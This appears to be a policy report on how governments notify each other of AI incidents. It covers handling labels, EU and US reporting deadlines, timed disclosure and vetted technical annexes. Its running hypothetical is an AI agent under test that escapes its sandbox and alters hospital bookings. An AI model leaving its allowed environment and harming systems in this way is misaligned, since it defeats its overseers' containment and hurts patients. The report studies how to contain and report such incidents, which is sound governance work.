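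In Washington, this looks like a way to collect flaws for use in cyberattacks. *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), a report to Congress by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, describes China as following different rules. Chinese companies, unlike American ones, have to hand over the flaws they find. But American agencies also keep some flaws secret for their own operations, under a review process that the White House made public in 2017, so a Chinese sender has a similar reason for caution.

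Suppose State B had such a law, and State A gave one of State B's developers the exact setting that let the agent out, marked TLP:RED. The developer uses the same test software, so it would now know of a flaw in a product it uses. It is unclear whether the Chinese rule would cover a flaw that a company learned of in confidence from a foreign government, but a company that had watched Alibaba lose a partnership would probably report it. The setting could then be in a government database ten days before the supplier's fix.

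A message that describes only symptoms, such as "appointments have disappeared", is much less likely to trigger such a duty because it does not describe a flaw. This is another reason to leave the cause out of an early message. The rule may also restrict messages leaving China. According to SecurityWeek, quoted in WLUG's *Will a New Law Help the Chinese Government Stockpile Zero-Days?*, a Chinese citizen who finds an unknown flaw is not allowed to share it with anyone outside China except the product's maker. A Chinese expert might therefore need special permission to explain such a flaw to an American counterpart.

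### Marking the hospital message

State A can now mark its message to State B. It sets PAP:GREEN for the whole message because the agent has stopped and hospitals may block the agent's addresses without alerting anyone. The TLP labels vary within the message.

| Part of the message | TLP label | Added restriction or permission |
|---|---|---|
| Time, symptoms, whether the changes continue | GREEN | The community is hospitals and health authorities in State B |
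| Advice on backups, telephoning patients and disconnecting the software | GREEN | The same community |
| Name and version of the scheduling software | AMBER | For hospitals that use it, their contractors and the supplier |
| List of 40 hospitals | AMBER+STRICT | Each hospital may learn that it is on the list |
| Addresses from which the agent connected | AMBER | For hospitals and their contractors, who may search for the addresses and block them but not probe them |
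| Severity, cause, whether it looks deliberate, and the entry on the model | AMBER+STRICT | The head of government's office and the defence ministry may also read it |
| Duty engineer's contact details, report number, next update | AMBER+STRICT | None |

The exercise shows that the draft was wrong to put the software's name and the list of hospitals together in Attachment 1. Every hospital with the software needs the name, but almost nobody needs the list. With a single label, State B would have to either leave hospitals uninformed or show all of them where the agent got in. State A should split the attachment before it sends anything.

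The permission for contractors is also needed. Without it, if State B's officer passed the software's name to a hospital and re-marked it AMBER+STRICT, as CISA advises, the hospital could not tell the outside firm that runs its computers, which may be the only one able to restore the bookings. State A might want to limit the permission to firms based in State B, as one of CISA's sample caveats does with the word "domestic", but a hospital whose contractor is abroad would then need an exception during an emergency.

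The strictest labels do not necessarily produce the smallest readership. State A wants State B's defence ministry to read that the incident does not look deliberate. If State B's contact office interpreted AMBER+STRICT as American agencies do, it would have to withhold that statement from the ministry.

State A should also expect the GREEN text to reach a journalist within hours, since thousands of hospital employees may see it. It helps to put that text on its own page, so that the officer can forward it without having to cut anything out or risk sending the wrong attachment.

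### A one-page handling agreement

These restrictions are too long to negotiate at night. The two states could settle most of them beforehand in an agreement like the sample below.

1. This agreement covers every AI incident notification between State A and State B, including attachments, replies and telephone calls. It is a political commitment and not a treaty.
2. Both states use the TLP 2.0 and PAP labels in their original form, with the explanations in Annex 1. The recipient treats anything without a TLP label as TLP:AMBER+STRICT, and anything without a PAP label as PAP:AMBER.
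3. "Organisation" means the offices that the recipient names in Annex 2. A ministry, party body, military unit or intelligence service that Annex 2 does not name is outside it.
4. "Clients" means the operators of affected systems and the contractors who maintain those systems. "Community" means the group that the sender names. If the sender names none, the recipient treats GREEN as AMBER.
5. A national laboratory or private AI developer may receive AMBER or stricter information only if Annex 2 names it, if it operates an affected system, or if the sender agrees. The sender answers requests within four hours.
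6. The recipient may use the information to find, contain and repair the incident, to warn people in danger and to prevent a recurrence. It will not use the information to attack or probe computer systems, to make an AI model more capable, to help its companies compete, or to justify penalties against the sender or the sender's companies.
7. Only the sender may widen a marking. If lives are in immediate danger and the sender does not answer within 30 minutes, the recipient may pass on symptoms and protective steps, and informs the sender at once.
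8. Annex 3 lists the laws that may require either state to disclose information or pass it to other authorities. If such a law applies, the recipient tells the sender beforehand where it can, and otherwise within 24 hours, and discloses no more than the law requires.
9. Either state may say publicly that it has received a notification. It quotes the notification only with the sender's consent.
10. A state that discovers a breach reports it within 24 hours. The other state may then withhold detailed attachments, but continues to send urgent warnings.
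11. The agreement lasts for two years. Limits on information already sent continue until the sender lifts them.

The default in the second clause reverses ordinary practice. CISA advises people in a discussion to treat unlabelled remarks as TLP:CLEAR. That is reasonable at a conference, but on a call between two duty engineers it would let either side publish whatever the other forgot to label.

The third and sixth clauses would be the hardest to negotiate. Beijing would have to state whether the Party side of the Cyberspace Administration is a recipient, and Washington would have to do the same for its intelligence agencies. Either government might leave those bodies out of Annex 2 and show them the messages anyway, and the other could not easily find out. The ban on penalties would probably meet resistance in Washington too, because the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, also administers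 export controls. An official there who had read a Chinese notification would find it hard to disregard when reviewing a later licence application.

Annex 3 may be the most valuable part, because it does not depend on good faith. If China lists its vulnerability rule and the United States lists its disclosure law, each sender knows before an emergency which facts the recipient may be unable to protect, and can leave them out. The agreement would also help an honest official in the receiving government, who could point to a written commitment if another ministry asked for the file. It would do little against a government that intended to break it. State A should therefore assume that State B's intelligence service will read everything it sends, whatever the label, and weigh the strategic harm of that before sharing a fact.

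## Releasing more detail as time passes

State B's officer can see from a handling marking who may read a fact today, but who should read it changes as the incident develops. For example, disclosing the exact setting that let the agent out is much less dangerous once most developers have installed the fix. Timed escalation is a schedule for giving recipients more detail as hours and days pass, or as particular events happen. European cybersecurity law already uses such a schedule. Most rules for AI developers allow much more time for reporting, which limits how quickly one government can warn another.

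### Three reports in a month

The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), usually called NIS2, covers organisations in essential sectors such as energy, banking and health. These organisations report significant incidents to a national authority or to the country's computer security incident response team (CSIRT). Springlex (2022), an online edition of EU law, lists the reporting stages.

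| Stage | Deadline | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Early warning | 24 hours after the organisation becomes aware | Whether it suspects an unlawful or malicious act, and whether the incident could affect other countries |
| Notification | 72 hours after it becomes aware | Updates, a first assessment of severity and impact, and any indicators of compromise |
| Intermediate report | When the authority asks | Changes since the last report |
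| Final report | One month after the notification | Detailed description, likely threat or root cause, countermeasures, effects abroad |

Indicators of compromise are traces of an intruder, such as the internet addresses from which the agent connected to the hospitals.

The early warning contains almost nothing about how the incident happened. Its two questions help the authority judge whether to expect an attacker and whether to consider effects on other countries. The *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* limits this warning to what the authority needs to know about the incident. The organisation reports the cause last, and even then may give only the likely cause.

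The law firm Hannes Snellman describes two further rules that would suit an AI channel. If the incident is still going on when the final report is due, the organisation sends a progress report instead, then sends the final report within a month of dealing with the incident. The authority also replies to the early warning, within 24 hours where possible. Replying takes little effort, and State A would then know that somebody in State B had read the message.

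NIS2 is least precise about notification between countries. An authority that learns of an incident affecting other member states must inform them "without undue delay", but the directive sets no deadline in hours. It also requires the victim to report the incident. If States A and B were both members, State B's hospitals would have to report their missing appointments, but State A's developer might have no duty to report unless it also ran a covered service such as cloud computing.

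### The Cyber Resilience Act's delay rule

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act puts a similar duty on manufacturers of software and connected devices. Its reporting rules have applied since 11 September 2026, according to *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026), a paper on keeping evidence about AI agents. A manufacturer must report when it learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product, or that a severe incident has affected the product's security.

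For an exploited flaw, the manufacturer sends a warning within 24 hours and names the member states where it knows the product is on sale. Within 72 hours it describes the general nature of the flaw and the attack, and the steps users can take. The final report is due 14 days after a fix or workaround becomes available, so the manufacturer does not owe a full account of the flaw while users still have no protection against it.

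Each report goes to one national CSIRT and to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Under Article 16, the CSIRT must pass it without delay to its counterparts in the countries where the product is on sale. In exceptional circumstances, particularly when the manufacturer asks, the CSIRT may hold the report back on justified cybersecurity grounds for as long as strictly necessary. It must immediately tell ENISA its reasons and when it expects to release the report.

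A stricter version covers "particularly exceptional" cases, for example when passing on the details would create an imminent high risk. Even ENISA then learns only that the manufacturer has sent a notification, the general nature of the product and the attack, and that someone has raised security grounds for delay. If ENISA concludes from this that the whole internal market is at risk, it recommends that the CSIRT release everything.

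This is probably the closest thing in force to tiered disclosure between governments. Holding a report back leaves a record that others can see, and the CSIRT has to commit to a date. However, the rule sets no maximum delay, and it relies on ENISA, an agency that all the members accept. Washington and Beijing share no such agency. State A could partly make up for this by adding a one-line reason and a date for the next decision to every entry it marks "withheld".

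It is less clear whether the Act would cover the flaw in the hospital case. The duty to report an exploited flaw applies when a *malicious* actor has used it, and State A's agent was carrying out a test when it found an open route. The supplier could therefore argue that nobody malicious was involved, but it might still have to report the case as a severe incident affecting the product's security.

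### How long AI developers may wait

Article 73 of the EU AI Act, which Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces with this year's amendments, requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report serious incidents. A provider must report as soon as it has established that its system probably caused the incident, and no later than 15 days after learning of it. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The provider may send an incomplete report first. National authorities must then notify the European Commission immediately, so the provider accounts for nearly all the permitted delay.

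Pustozerova and colleagues note that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (European Parliament and Council, 2026) postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk. Those rules will apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. A provider could therefore argue that it has no high-risk system yet, and so has nothing to report.

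Article 55 of the EU AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice translates this into deadlines in days for developers that have signed it, including a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches such as the theft of a model's weights.

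California's SB 53, in the text published by Counsel Stack, gives developers of advanced models 15 days to report an incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act uses California's definition of an incident, as Sidhu and colleagues point out, but sets a limit of 72 hours. The most similar Chinese rules, the national measures on reporting cybersecurity incidents, apply to anyone who operates a network in China, whether or not AI is involved.

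| Rule | Who reports to whom | First report | Later reports | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to national authorities or the EU's AI Office | 15 days; 10 after a death; 2 for the gravest disruption | A complete report, with no fixed date | Applies, but the high-risk rules do not yet |
| EU Code of Practice | Developers that have signed, to the AI Office | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, by type of harm | At least every four weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution | Voluntary, in use |
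| SB 53 | Developers of advanced models, to California's emergency services office | 15 days; 24 hours to a suitable authority if lives are in imminent danger | Optional amendments | In force |
| RAISE Act | Large developers, to New York State | 72 hours | Not compared here | Due to take effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Chinese measures | Network operators, to regulators | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 2 for central government bodies, 4 for most others | Review within 30 days of dealing with the incident | In force since November 2025 |

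A government cannot notify its neighbours of an incident within hours if its developers have days to report it. In the hospital case, the developer discovers at hour 9 that its agent has escaped. If the developer used all the time allowed, State A would hear at hour 13 under a four-hour limit, hour 33 under a 24-hour limit, and hour 81 under a 72-hour limit. Under a 15-day limit, it would hear on day 16, four days after the supplier had released its fix. State A can send its first message at hour 12 only because the developer reports much sooner than most of these rules require.

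Many of the rules would not require a report. The agent was an unreleased product in a laboratory test. The AI Act also covers incidents in approved tests under real-world conditions, but the developer thought its test was isolated from the world. SB 53 requires developers to report loss of control or stolen weights only if death or injury has resulted.

The American route is also indirect. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) runs a confidential portal for these reports, described in its *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. The office may forward a report to the federal government, but SB 53 does not require it to, and foreign governments are not among the permitted recipients. A warning to China would have to go from the company to Cal OES and then to the federal government, with no deadline for the second step.

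Chinese officials, who can expect a report from a Chinese bank within hours, might mistake two weeks of American silence for concealment when Washington did not know about the incident. This comparison makes China's reporting rules look slightly stronger than they are, since they concern networks inside the country. It is unclear whether they would require a Chinese developer to report an agent that had damaged only foreign systems.

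The two governments could reduce this problem without new legislation. CAISI could ask the developers whose models it tests to call it within a few hours if a model escapes, has its weights stolen, or gives expert help with a weapon. Companies could refuse, but a call commits them to much less than a formal report would.

### Why deadlines do not guarantee a report

Other countries would add few dependable deadlines. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examined 20 jurisdictions outside the United States and China and found 27 provisions on reporting serious incidents. Only six set a definite period, ranging from six hours in two Indian guidelines to 15 days in the EU. Most of the others use words such as "promptly" or leave the period to later rules, so it is hard to show that a company has missed a deadline.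 Nineteen of the 27 state no penalty for failing to report.

Many countries rely on reporting channels built for other incidents, such as data breaches or financial crime. This saves time because the regulator already knows the companies. But an AI incident that exposes no personal data, stops no service and involves no suspicious payment may not trigger a report through any of them.

A comparison from November 2026 points to a similar weakness between countries. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) assessed 24 countries, including the United States and China, using public information up to the end of August. About two-thirds had fairly stable arrangements for detecting signs of risk. Only about a quarter had such arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses, and fewer than 30 per cent (at most seven countries) had them for notifying other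 countries and holding joint exercises. The Conference is based in Beijing, and its method would miss any channel that governments keep secret. The comparison also did not cover deadlines, so a country with a slow system could still score well.

Even a strict deadline has no effect until somebody notices the incident. The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness* summarises a closed session of 36 experts, held in London in December 2025 as part of the Athens Roundtable conference. Participants thought that AI incidents come to light mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits. They also thought that developers know how a model behaves and its users see the damage, but confidentiality clauses in their contracts often stop them from seeing each other's data. These are impressions, but they are consistent with a study that Sidhu and colleagues cite, in which people,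 rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of incidents in generative AI cloud services.

A company can also delay becoming "aware", for instance by leaving an alarming log unread over a weekend. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* proposes records that nobody can alter unnoticed, which would help establish when a company detected an incident and what evidence it had at each stage. Such records would discourage backdating, but a company could still put off reading its logs.

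### Speed against accuracy

The Frontier Model Forum warns that tight deadlines produce unreliable reports. Participants in the Athens session similarly worried that mandatory systems encourage companies to file poor reports merely to comply. They also expected purely voluntary systems to miss serious harm, because companies fear lawsuits and bad publicity.

The Forum's warning applies most strongly to a deadline for a complete report, and much less to an early warning like NIS2's, which doesn't require the cause. State A's developer did not find the open route until hour 30, so a rule requiring the cause by hour 24 would have produced a guess. The developer could still have sent a useful message by then, describing only symptoms and protective steps. But even a short report takes engineers away from the incident, so a four-hour limit is reasonable only if one person can meet it by telephone.

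Fast reporting matters most for dangers such as stolen weights, where there is little time to intervene and nobody can track the harm. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) adds the condition that severe and irreversible harm is likely without action. A chatbot that gives poor tax advice probably meets none of these conditions, so a report in two weeks would do.

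Some facts also need more checking than others, even within one message. A wrong count of appointments would do little harm, but if State A wrongly reports that no other copy of the agent is running, hospitals may reconnect their systems and lose their bookings again.

Fear of blame slows reports as much as uncertainty does. According to act legal, the European Commission has made clear that reporting a serious incident involving a general-purpose model is not an admission of wrongdoing. Governments could give each other the same assurance without losing anything, and it would probably help an official who has to approve a message at night.

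### Release by clock and release by condition

With a schedule, recipients know when to expect more detail. A release condition is an event that allows detail to move to a wider tier. Four release conditions are particularly useful.

| Condition | Detail it can release | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Contained | Traces of the intruder, since nobody is left to tip off | Another copy may still be running |
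| Fixed | The exact cause | Many users may not have installed the fix |
| Independently discovered | The cause, to those who are exposed | The discoverer may be willing to keep quiet |
| Leaked | Whatever has leaked, with corrections, to everyone who must defend against it | Confirming a rumour can make it more useful to attackers |

If State A relied on a fixed schedule alone, it would release some facts too early and others too late. Sending the exact setting to every government on day 10 would disclose it two days before the fix existed. If no release were scheduled between hours 24 and 72, other developers would not receive the instruction to disconnect until 42 hours after the engineers had found the cause. An attacker who knew the schedule could also prepare for the release date.

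Timed disclosure also needs a starting point, but some harms have no hour 0. For example, Gomez, Harré and colleagues discuss OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07 per cent of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. They suggest an approach used by banks, which expect a certain level of fraud and raise the alarm when losses exceed it. A government could similarly notify others when the rate of harm changed abnormally.

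If release depends only on conditions, the originator has too much control, because State A decides whether the incident is contained and whether enough developers have installed the fix. It could delay an embarrassing report for months by not declaring that either condition has been met, and State B could not tell an honest delay from a dishonest one. The supplier would also be under less pressure to finish the fix.

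State A should be required to write on set dates, and the conditions should determine what it may add. At each date, State A either releases the next level of detail or states what it is withholding, why, and when it will decide again. If there is a leak, State A should decide immediately rather than wait for the next date.

The sharing rule, B > p × L + S, helps separate a leak from an independent discovery. Take the day 3 figures for State B's government, and suppose someone posts the setting on a criminal forum on day 5. A further leak would then add perhaps $3 million of harm instead of $60 million, so sharing costs 0.1 × $3 million + $1 million = $1.3 million. That is less than the $2 million of harm sharing would prevent, so State A should share.

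Suppose instead that a researcher in State B finds the setting and agrees to keep it secret. This suggests that attackers might find it too. If State A puts the chance that they find it before the fix at one half, a leak would add about $30 million of harm, and sharing costs $4 million. State A should still withhold the setting from State B's government, but it should tell the researcher when to expect the fix.

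### The timetable for the hospital incident

State A's timetable starts at the beginning of the disruption, because that is when the harm to State B's hospitals begins. Timetables under the European laws would start at hour 9, when the developer became aware of the disruption.

| Time | Event | Public | State B's government | Vetted experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hour 2 | Appointments are disappearing, and State A does not know | Nothing | Nothing from State A | Nothing |
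| Hour 12 | The developer has stopped the agent | Nothing yet | The first message | Nothing |
| Hour 24 | Promised update | An AI agent under test disrupted 52 hospitals and has stopped; patients should confirm urgent appointments | 7,200 changed appointments; no other copy is running; cause still unknown | Nothing |
| Hour 30 | Engineers find the cause | No change | AI developers should disconnect their test environments from the internet | State A begins to arrange access |
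| Hour 72 | Experts are ready to test a fix | Progress in restoring bookings | The cause is a fault in shared test software; expected date of the fix | The exact setting and an edited log |
| Day 12 | The supplier releases the fix | A fix is available | Name of the test software, and the version to install | The released fix, to check for ways around it |
| Day 16 | Most developers have installed it | No change | The exact setting | Remaining questions |
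| Day 30 | Final report | The cause in plain language, and the setting if the risk is low enough | Full sequence of events, confirmed harm, and changes to testing | Results of the tests on the fix |

At hour 2, State B, which would normally receive the warning, knows more than State A, which would send it. If one of State B's hospitals traced the strange connections to State A and State B's government asked about them, State A could perhaps find the developer and have the agent stopped several hours earlier. The channel should therefore accept questions as well as notifications, including from a government that cannot yet say whether AI is involved.

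The update at hour 24 contains little new information, but State A promised it in the first message. The instruction goes out at hour 30, as soon as the cause is known, because waiting until hour 72 would leave other test environments open for almost two more days.

Day 12, when the fix becomes available, is the most delicate date. Secrecy begins to offer less protection then, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software and work out what the supplier changed. State A and State B should both press developers to install the fix that day. State A still withholds the setting until day 16, because a precise description would make it easier for less skilled attackers to find.

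Whether State A publishes on day 30 depends on how many developers remain exposed. If the benefit and the strategic cost stay as they were on day 16, publishing becomes worthwhile once the harm it would do falls from $5 million to below $3 million. State A might estimate the harm at $2 million by day 30 and publish. If a large group of developers had still not installed the fix, State A would publish only the plain account and set a new date for the remaining details.

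The supplier could also miss its date. If the fix slipped from day 12 to day 25, State A would still write on day 12 to give the reason and the new date. Developers would have to keep their test environments disconnected for another 13 days, and some would probably reconnect them quietly. Because the $2 million estimate assumed that developers would follow the instruction, State A might then have to reconsider sooner than planned whether State B's government needs the exact setting.

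## Running a restricted technical annex for vetted experts

From hour 72 of the hospital incident, a few outside experts know the exact setting that let the agent out, about nine days before the supplier can release a fix. State A accepts this risk so that the experts can test the fix. It can reduce the risk by carefully choosing what the annex contains and who reads it, and by agreeing with readers beforehand on what they may do with the information.

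Two existing arrangements give technical readers far more information than the public gets. The International Reporting System for Operating Experience (IRS), run by the IAEA and the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency (NEA), collects reports of events at nuclear power plants. The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) gives security firms early details of flaws in Microsoft's products so that they can protect customers before attackers exploit the flaws. Both have members from rival states, and MAPP has faced repeated suspicions of leaks.

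### What goes in and what stays out

A full IRS report is a good starting point for an annex. According to NEA and IAEA's *Nuclear Power Plant Operating Experiences from the IAEA/NEA Incident Reporting System 2015-2017* (2020), such a report contains a narrative of the event, its direct causes and consequences, a root cause analysis if one exists, the corrective actions and the lessons, often with photographs or diagrams. Under the system's original guidelines, in the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council concerning the Operation of a Nuclear Power Plant*, reports should also explain how the plant detected the incident and include design details only where these help a reader understand what happened.

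An AI annex needs five similar parts.

| Part | What an expert can do with it | What the originator removes |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Judge whether the same fault exists elsewhere | Code that exploits the fault |
| Affected components | Identify other products that use them | Source code unrelated to the fault |
| Logs | Test the explanation against the evidence | Passwords, live access tokens, personal data, exact steps of a break-in |
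| Signs of recurrence | Write a rule that raises an alarm | Details of the developer's own monitoring |
| Checks on the fix | Look for cases that the supplier missed | Attacks that still work on other products |

Logs matter more here than in a nuclear report. Jackson and colleagues point out that engineers can specify and bound the ways a reactor fails, but not the ways an advanced model fails in an open-ended environment. A nuclear engineer who reads that a valve stuck knows roughly what to inspect. When an agent leaves its test environment, experts need the logs to see what it did next, because the developer's explanation may have missed something.

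Even the annex excludes model weights, because State A could never take them back. Experts rarely need them to test a repair. If someone wants to know how the agent behaves once the route is closed, the developer can run that test and share the result.

Working attack material should stay out too. In MAPP this takes the form of proof-of-concept code, which demonstrates a flaw by imitating real malicious software. Satter explains in *Microsoft scales back Chinese access to cyber early warning system* that such code helps defenders secure their systems quickly, but attackers can also use it to get ahead of them. State A's engineers could keep the code on an isolated computer and run it against the repaired software while the experts watch. A sceptical expert should be able to choose the test conditions, since otherwise State A could pick only conditions that the fix passes.

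State A's own investigators would see much more. In *AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime*, Ortega (2025) proposed that after an incident an American agency should get documents, technical results, extensive black-box access to the AI system (sending it inputs and studying the outputs) and some white-box access (looking inside the model). The proposal concentrates on systems already in public use, so it might not cover an agent still under test.

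Foreign experts would probably lose less from not having white-box access than they might fear. Ortega notes that interpretability tools cannot yet reliably explain a model's outputs, and wants white-box access mainly to speed up the investigation. An expert without it would work more slowly, but State A's investigators could answer specific questions about what they had found inside the model.

### Who chooses the experts

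In the nuclear system, each country chooses its own authorised users, who submit its reports and pass on what they learn from others. Users receive passwords on a need-to-know basis. The system serves regulators, plant operators, manufacturers and universities. According to the IAEA's *Incident Reporting Systems for Nuclear Installations*, 37 countries took part in 2022. Members include the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran, India and Pakistan.

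Reports under the original guidelines were usually "Restricted", but a country with a sensitive report could ask for "Confidential", which limited the report to organisations and people on an agreed list. Anyone who wanted to distribute it further needed the reporting country's permission.

Rivals can share these reports partly because few readers could use one to cause harm. An engineer who learns why a backup generator failed at a foreign plant cannot remotely make another one fail there. But anyone who knows about an unpatched vulnerability in widely used test software can try to exploit it from another continent. Reporting to the IRS is also voluntary, so a country can withhold an event that would reveal too much.

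NEA and IAEA also argue that restricting access to specialists encourages plants to be open about what went wrong. The public gets a periodic summary, known as the Blue Book. The edition published in 2020 drew on 246 reports from 2015–2017, found human performance problems in 62 per cent of them, and described six events in more detail. It also noted that similar events had recurred, which suggests that some plants had the lessons but did not apply them effectively. An AI annex could fail in the same way if its readers had no authority to change anything at home.

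Microsoft itself chooses which firms may see its data before publication. Applicants must sign a non-disclosure agreement, sell products that actively protect Microsoft's customers, and show that they can keep the data safe until then. They may not make tools for attacking networks, and they must disclose any obligation to report flaws to third parties.

Neither method would work unchanged between rival governments. State B could send intelligence officers if it alone chose the experts, and State A, if given the choice, could pick people who would never embarrass it. State B should nominate candidates, and State A should be able to refuse up to half of them without giving a reason, since the reason might be secret. State A would have to explain any further refusal. Each candidate would declare any duty to report flaws, as Microsoft's partners do.

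### The suspected leak before the SharePoint attacks

In July 2025, hackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software. They broke into more than 400 government agencies and companies, including the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons, according to Claims Journal's *Microsoft Curbs Early Access for Chinese Firms to Notifications About Cybersecurity Flaws* (2025). The attacks began shortly before Microsoft planned to release its fix, and Microsoft investigated whether a MAPP partner had leaked information about the flaws.

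The programme had about 100 partners. The Wire China's *Microsoft's Hacking Headache* (2025) counted at least 19 Chinese companies among them, while Microsoft's own list included at least a dozen.

| Claim | What supports it |
|---|---|
| Partners learned of the flaws on 24 June, 3 July and 7 July, and the first known attempts to exploit them came on 7 July | Reuters reported the dates of the notices, and Microsoft gave the date of the attempts |
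| Chinese state-backed groups carried out at least some of the attacks | Microsoft and others blame them, and Beijing denies involvement |
| A MAPP partner leaked the flaws | Suspicion based largely on timing. Microsoft spoke of "multiple working theories" and gave no findings |
| Two or more Chinese partners leaked flaws in Microsoft's Exchange email software in 2021 | Microsoft's suspicion |
| A Chinese partner, Hangzhou DPTech, broke its non-disclosure agreement in an earlier case | Microsoft's finding in 2012, after which it expelled the company |

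The DPTech case is by far the strongest evidence that a partner has misused the programme. *MAPP Update* (Wee, 2012) announced both the finding and DPTech's expulsion on Microsoft's behalf. In the SharePoint case, a leak would explain the timing, but the hackers could also have found the flaws on their own. Microsoft sent the earliest notice 13 days before it saw any attempt to exploit the flaws, and a leak could have come from any of the hundred or so partners.

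Without publicly settling the question, Microsoft stopped giving proof-of-concept code to partners in countries that require companies to report flaws to the government, including China. These partners would instead get a general written description when the fixes came out. Previously, they had received information at least 24 hours before the fixes. *Microsoft Severs Chinese Access to Cybersecurity Vulnerability Information* (2025), a brief from the American think tank FDD, overstates the change, since the Chinese firms kept some access.

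Microsoft's programme now has four tiers, and its rules again give these partners a little advance notice.

| Tier | Notice before the monthly update | Partners |
|---|---|---|
| Entry | 6 hours | Includes all partners with a legal duty to disclose flaws, who get general information without proof-of-concept code |
| Entry+ | 24 hours | Those with no such duty |
| ANS (Advance Notification Service) | 5 days | Experienced partners that share threat data and protect customers effectively |
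| Validate | By invitation | Highly trusted partners that test Microsoft's guidance |

A test based on a partner's legal duties is easy to apply and doesn't require Microsoft to prove that anyone leaked. But it is crude, because it treats a careful company in China like a careless one, and it would miss a government that pressured companies without passing a law. Dakota Cary, who co-wrote the Atlantic Council study of China's rule, welcomed the restrictions because Chinese partners "have to respond to incentives from the government", a concern that extends beyond legal duties.

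### Whether a rival's experts can be vetted

Some officials will conclude that State A can never adequately vet an expert from a rival, State B. Vetting examines an expert's past, but State B may later demand what the expert has learned, and an expert with a family and a career there may find it hard to refuse. State A also cannot check for ties to State B's intelligence service, because State B holds the relevant records. A non-disclosure agreement would be hard to enforce in State B's courts, and expelling the expert would not protect a setting that the expert had already memorised, which could take only a minute.

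This argument is largely right about vetting. The usual reply is that the annex can include only what helps engineers detect and repair the fault, which makes the reader's loyalty matter less. Microsoft's restrictions take roughly this approach, since its Chinese partners still receive a description of each flaw.

The reply works well for detection. If an expert learns that an agent outside its test environment leaves a certain pattern in network records, State B's developers can look for that pattern, and an attacker gains little. The reply works less well for repair. In the hospital case, an engineer needs to know the setting itself to test the fix, and a description precise enough for that would also help someone find the open route.

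State A should therefore divide the annex when a rival is involved. The rival's experts could read about detection immediately and about the cause after most developers had installed the fix. But if the supplier were a company in State B, its engineers would need the setting before anyone else, whatever State A thought of their government. The United States and China could easily face this problem, because developers in many countries use Chinese open models, and the Chinese company that made a faulty model might be best able to repair it.

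Dividing the annex prevents State B's experts from checking State A's explanation of the cause for almost two weeks. A specialist from a third country whom both governments trust could read everything and tell State B whether the evidence supports that explanation. State A should also expect State B to divide its own annexes in the same way after an incident there.

### Reading, reporting and losing access

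Microsoft once let the Chinese government inspect its source code for hidden backdoors at "transparency centers" in China. Claims Journal reports that nobody had visited one since 2019 and that Microsoft has closed them. Reading rooms like these let a suspicious government see evidence without taking it away. They suit a slow inspection better than an emergency, when experts may need to compare the evidence with records at home.

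Reading on site also protects long records better than short facts, because an expert cannot memorise a log with 100,000 lines but can easily remember one setting. State A therefore gains a good deal by keeping the log on its own computers, but very little by making experts travel to read a page about the cause. Copies are easier to work with, since experts can search them with their own tools and show them to colleagues whom State A has approved. MAPP partners receive data through an automated connection because they have to build protections from it within days or hours.

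A workable compromise is for State A to send copies of the detection material but provide the log only on computers in its embassies. If State B worries that State A would try to recruit its experts there, a university in a third country would be a better place.

The two governments also need to agree on what the experts may report at home. Under the nuclear system's original guidelines, a country's authorities who received a "Restricted" report could decide who else in the country might read it, as long as the use was official. Under the same rule, sharing the setting with State B's experts would be no different for State A from giving it to State B's whole government.

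An expert could instead report conclusions without the evidence behind them:

- whether the stated cause fits the evidence
- whether systems at home are at risk
- whether the fix appears to work
- whether people should take any further protective step

State A must not be able to veto the experts' conclusions. An expert who believes State A's account is false has to be free to tell State B. Otherwise, the annex would help State A silence its best-informed critics. An expert with a legal duty to report flaws should not see the setting until after the fix.

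Access should end when the experts finish their work, or earlier if one breaks the rules or takes a job that creates a conflict of interest. Microsoft asks its partners for feedback ten days after each update, and for a second report after 30 days on the protections they built. It may suspend partners who fall short. Experts on an AI annex could also lose access if they contributed nothing, because each extra reader adds to the risk of a leak. The duty of secrecy has to outlast the access, because experts may still remember the setting after State A cancels their passwords.

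### Standing access for defenders

State A takes 42 hours to arrange its annex, from the discovery of the cause at hour 30 until hour 72. It could act faster if it already had a list of approved experts. Anthropic assembled a somewhat similar group in April 2026 with Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview to find flaws in important software. The group included launch partners such as Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.

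Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more participants would join if they met its security requirements. Todd's *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* reports that by October Anthropic had merged the project with another of its access programmes to create three tiers. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) says the wider programme lets vetted security professionals test the company's strongest models with fewer safeguards.

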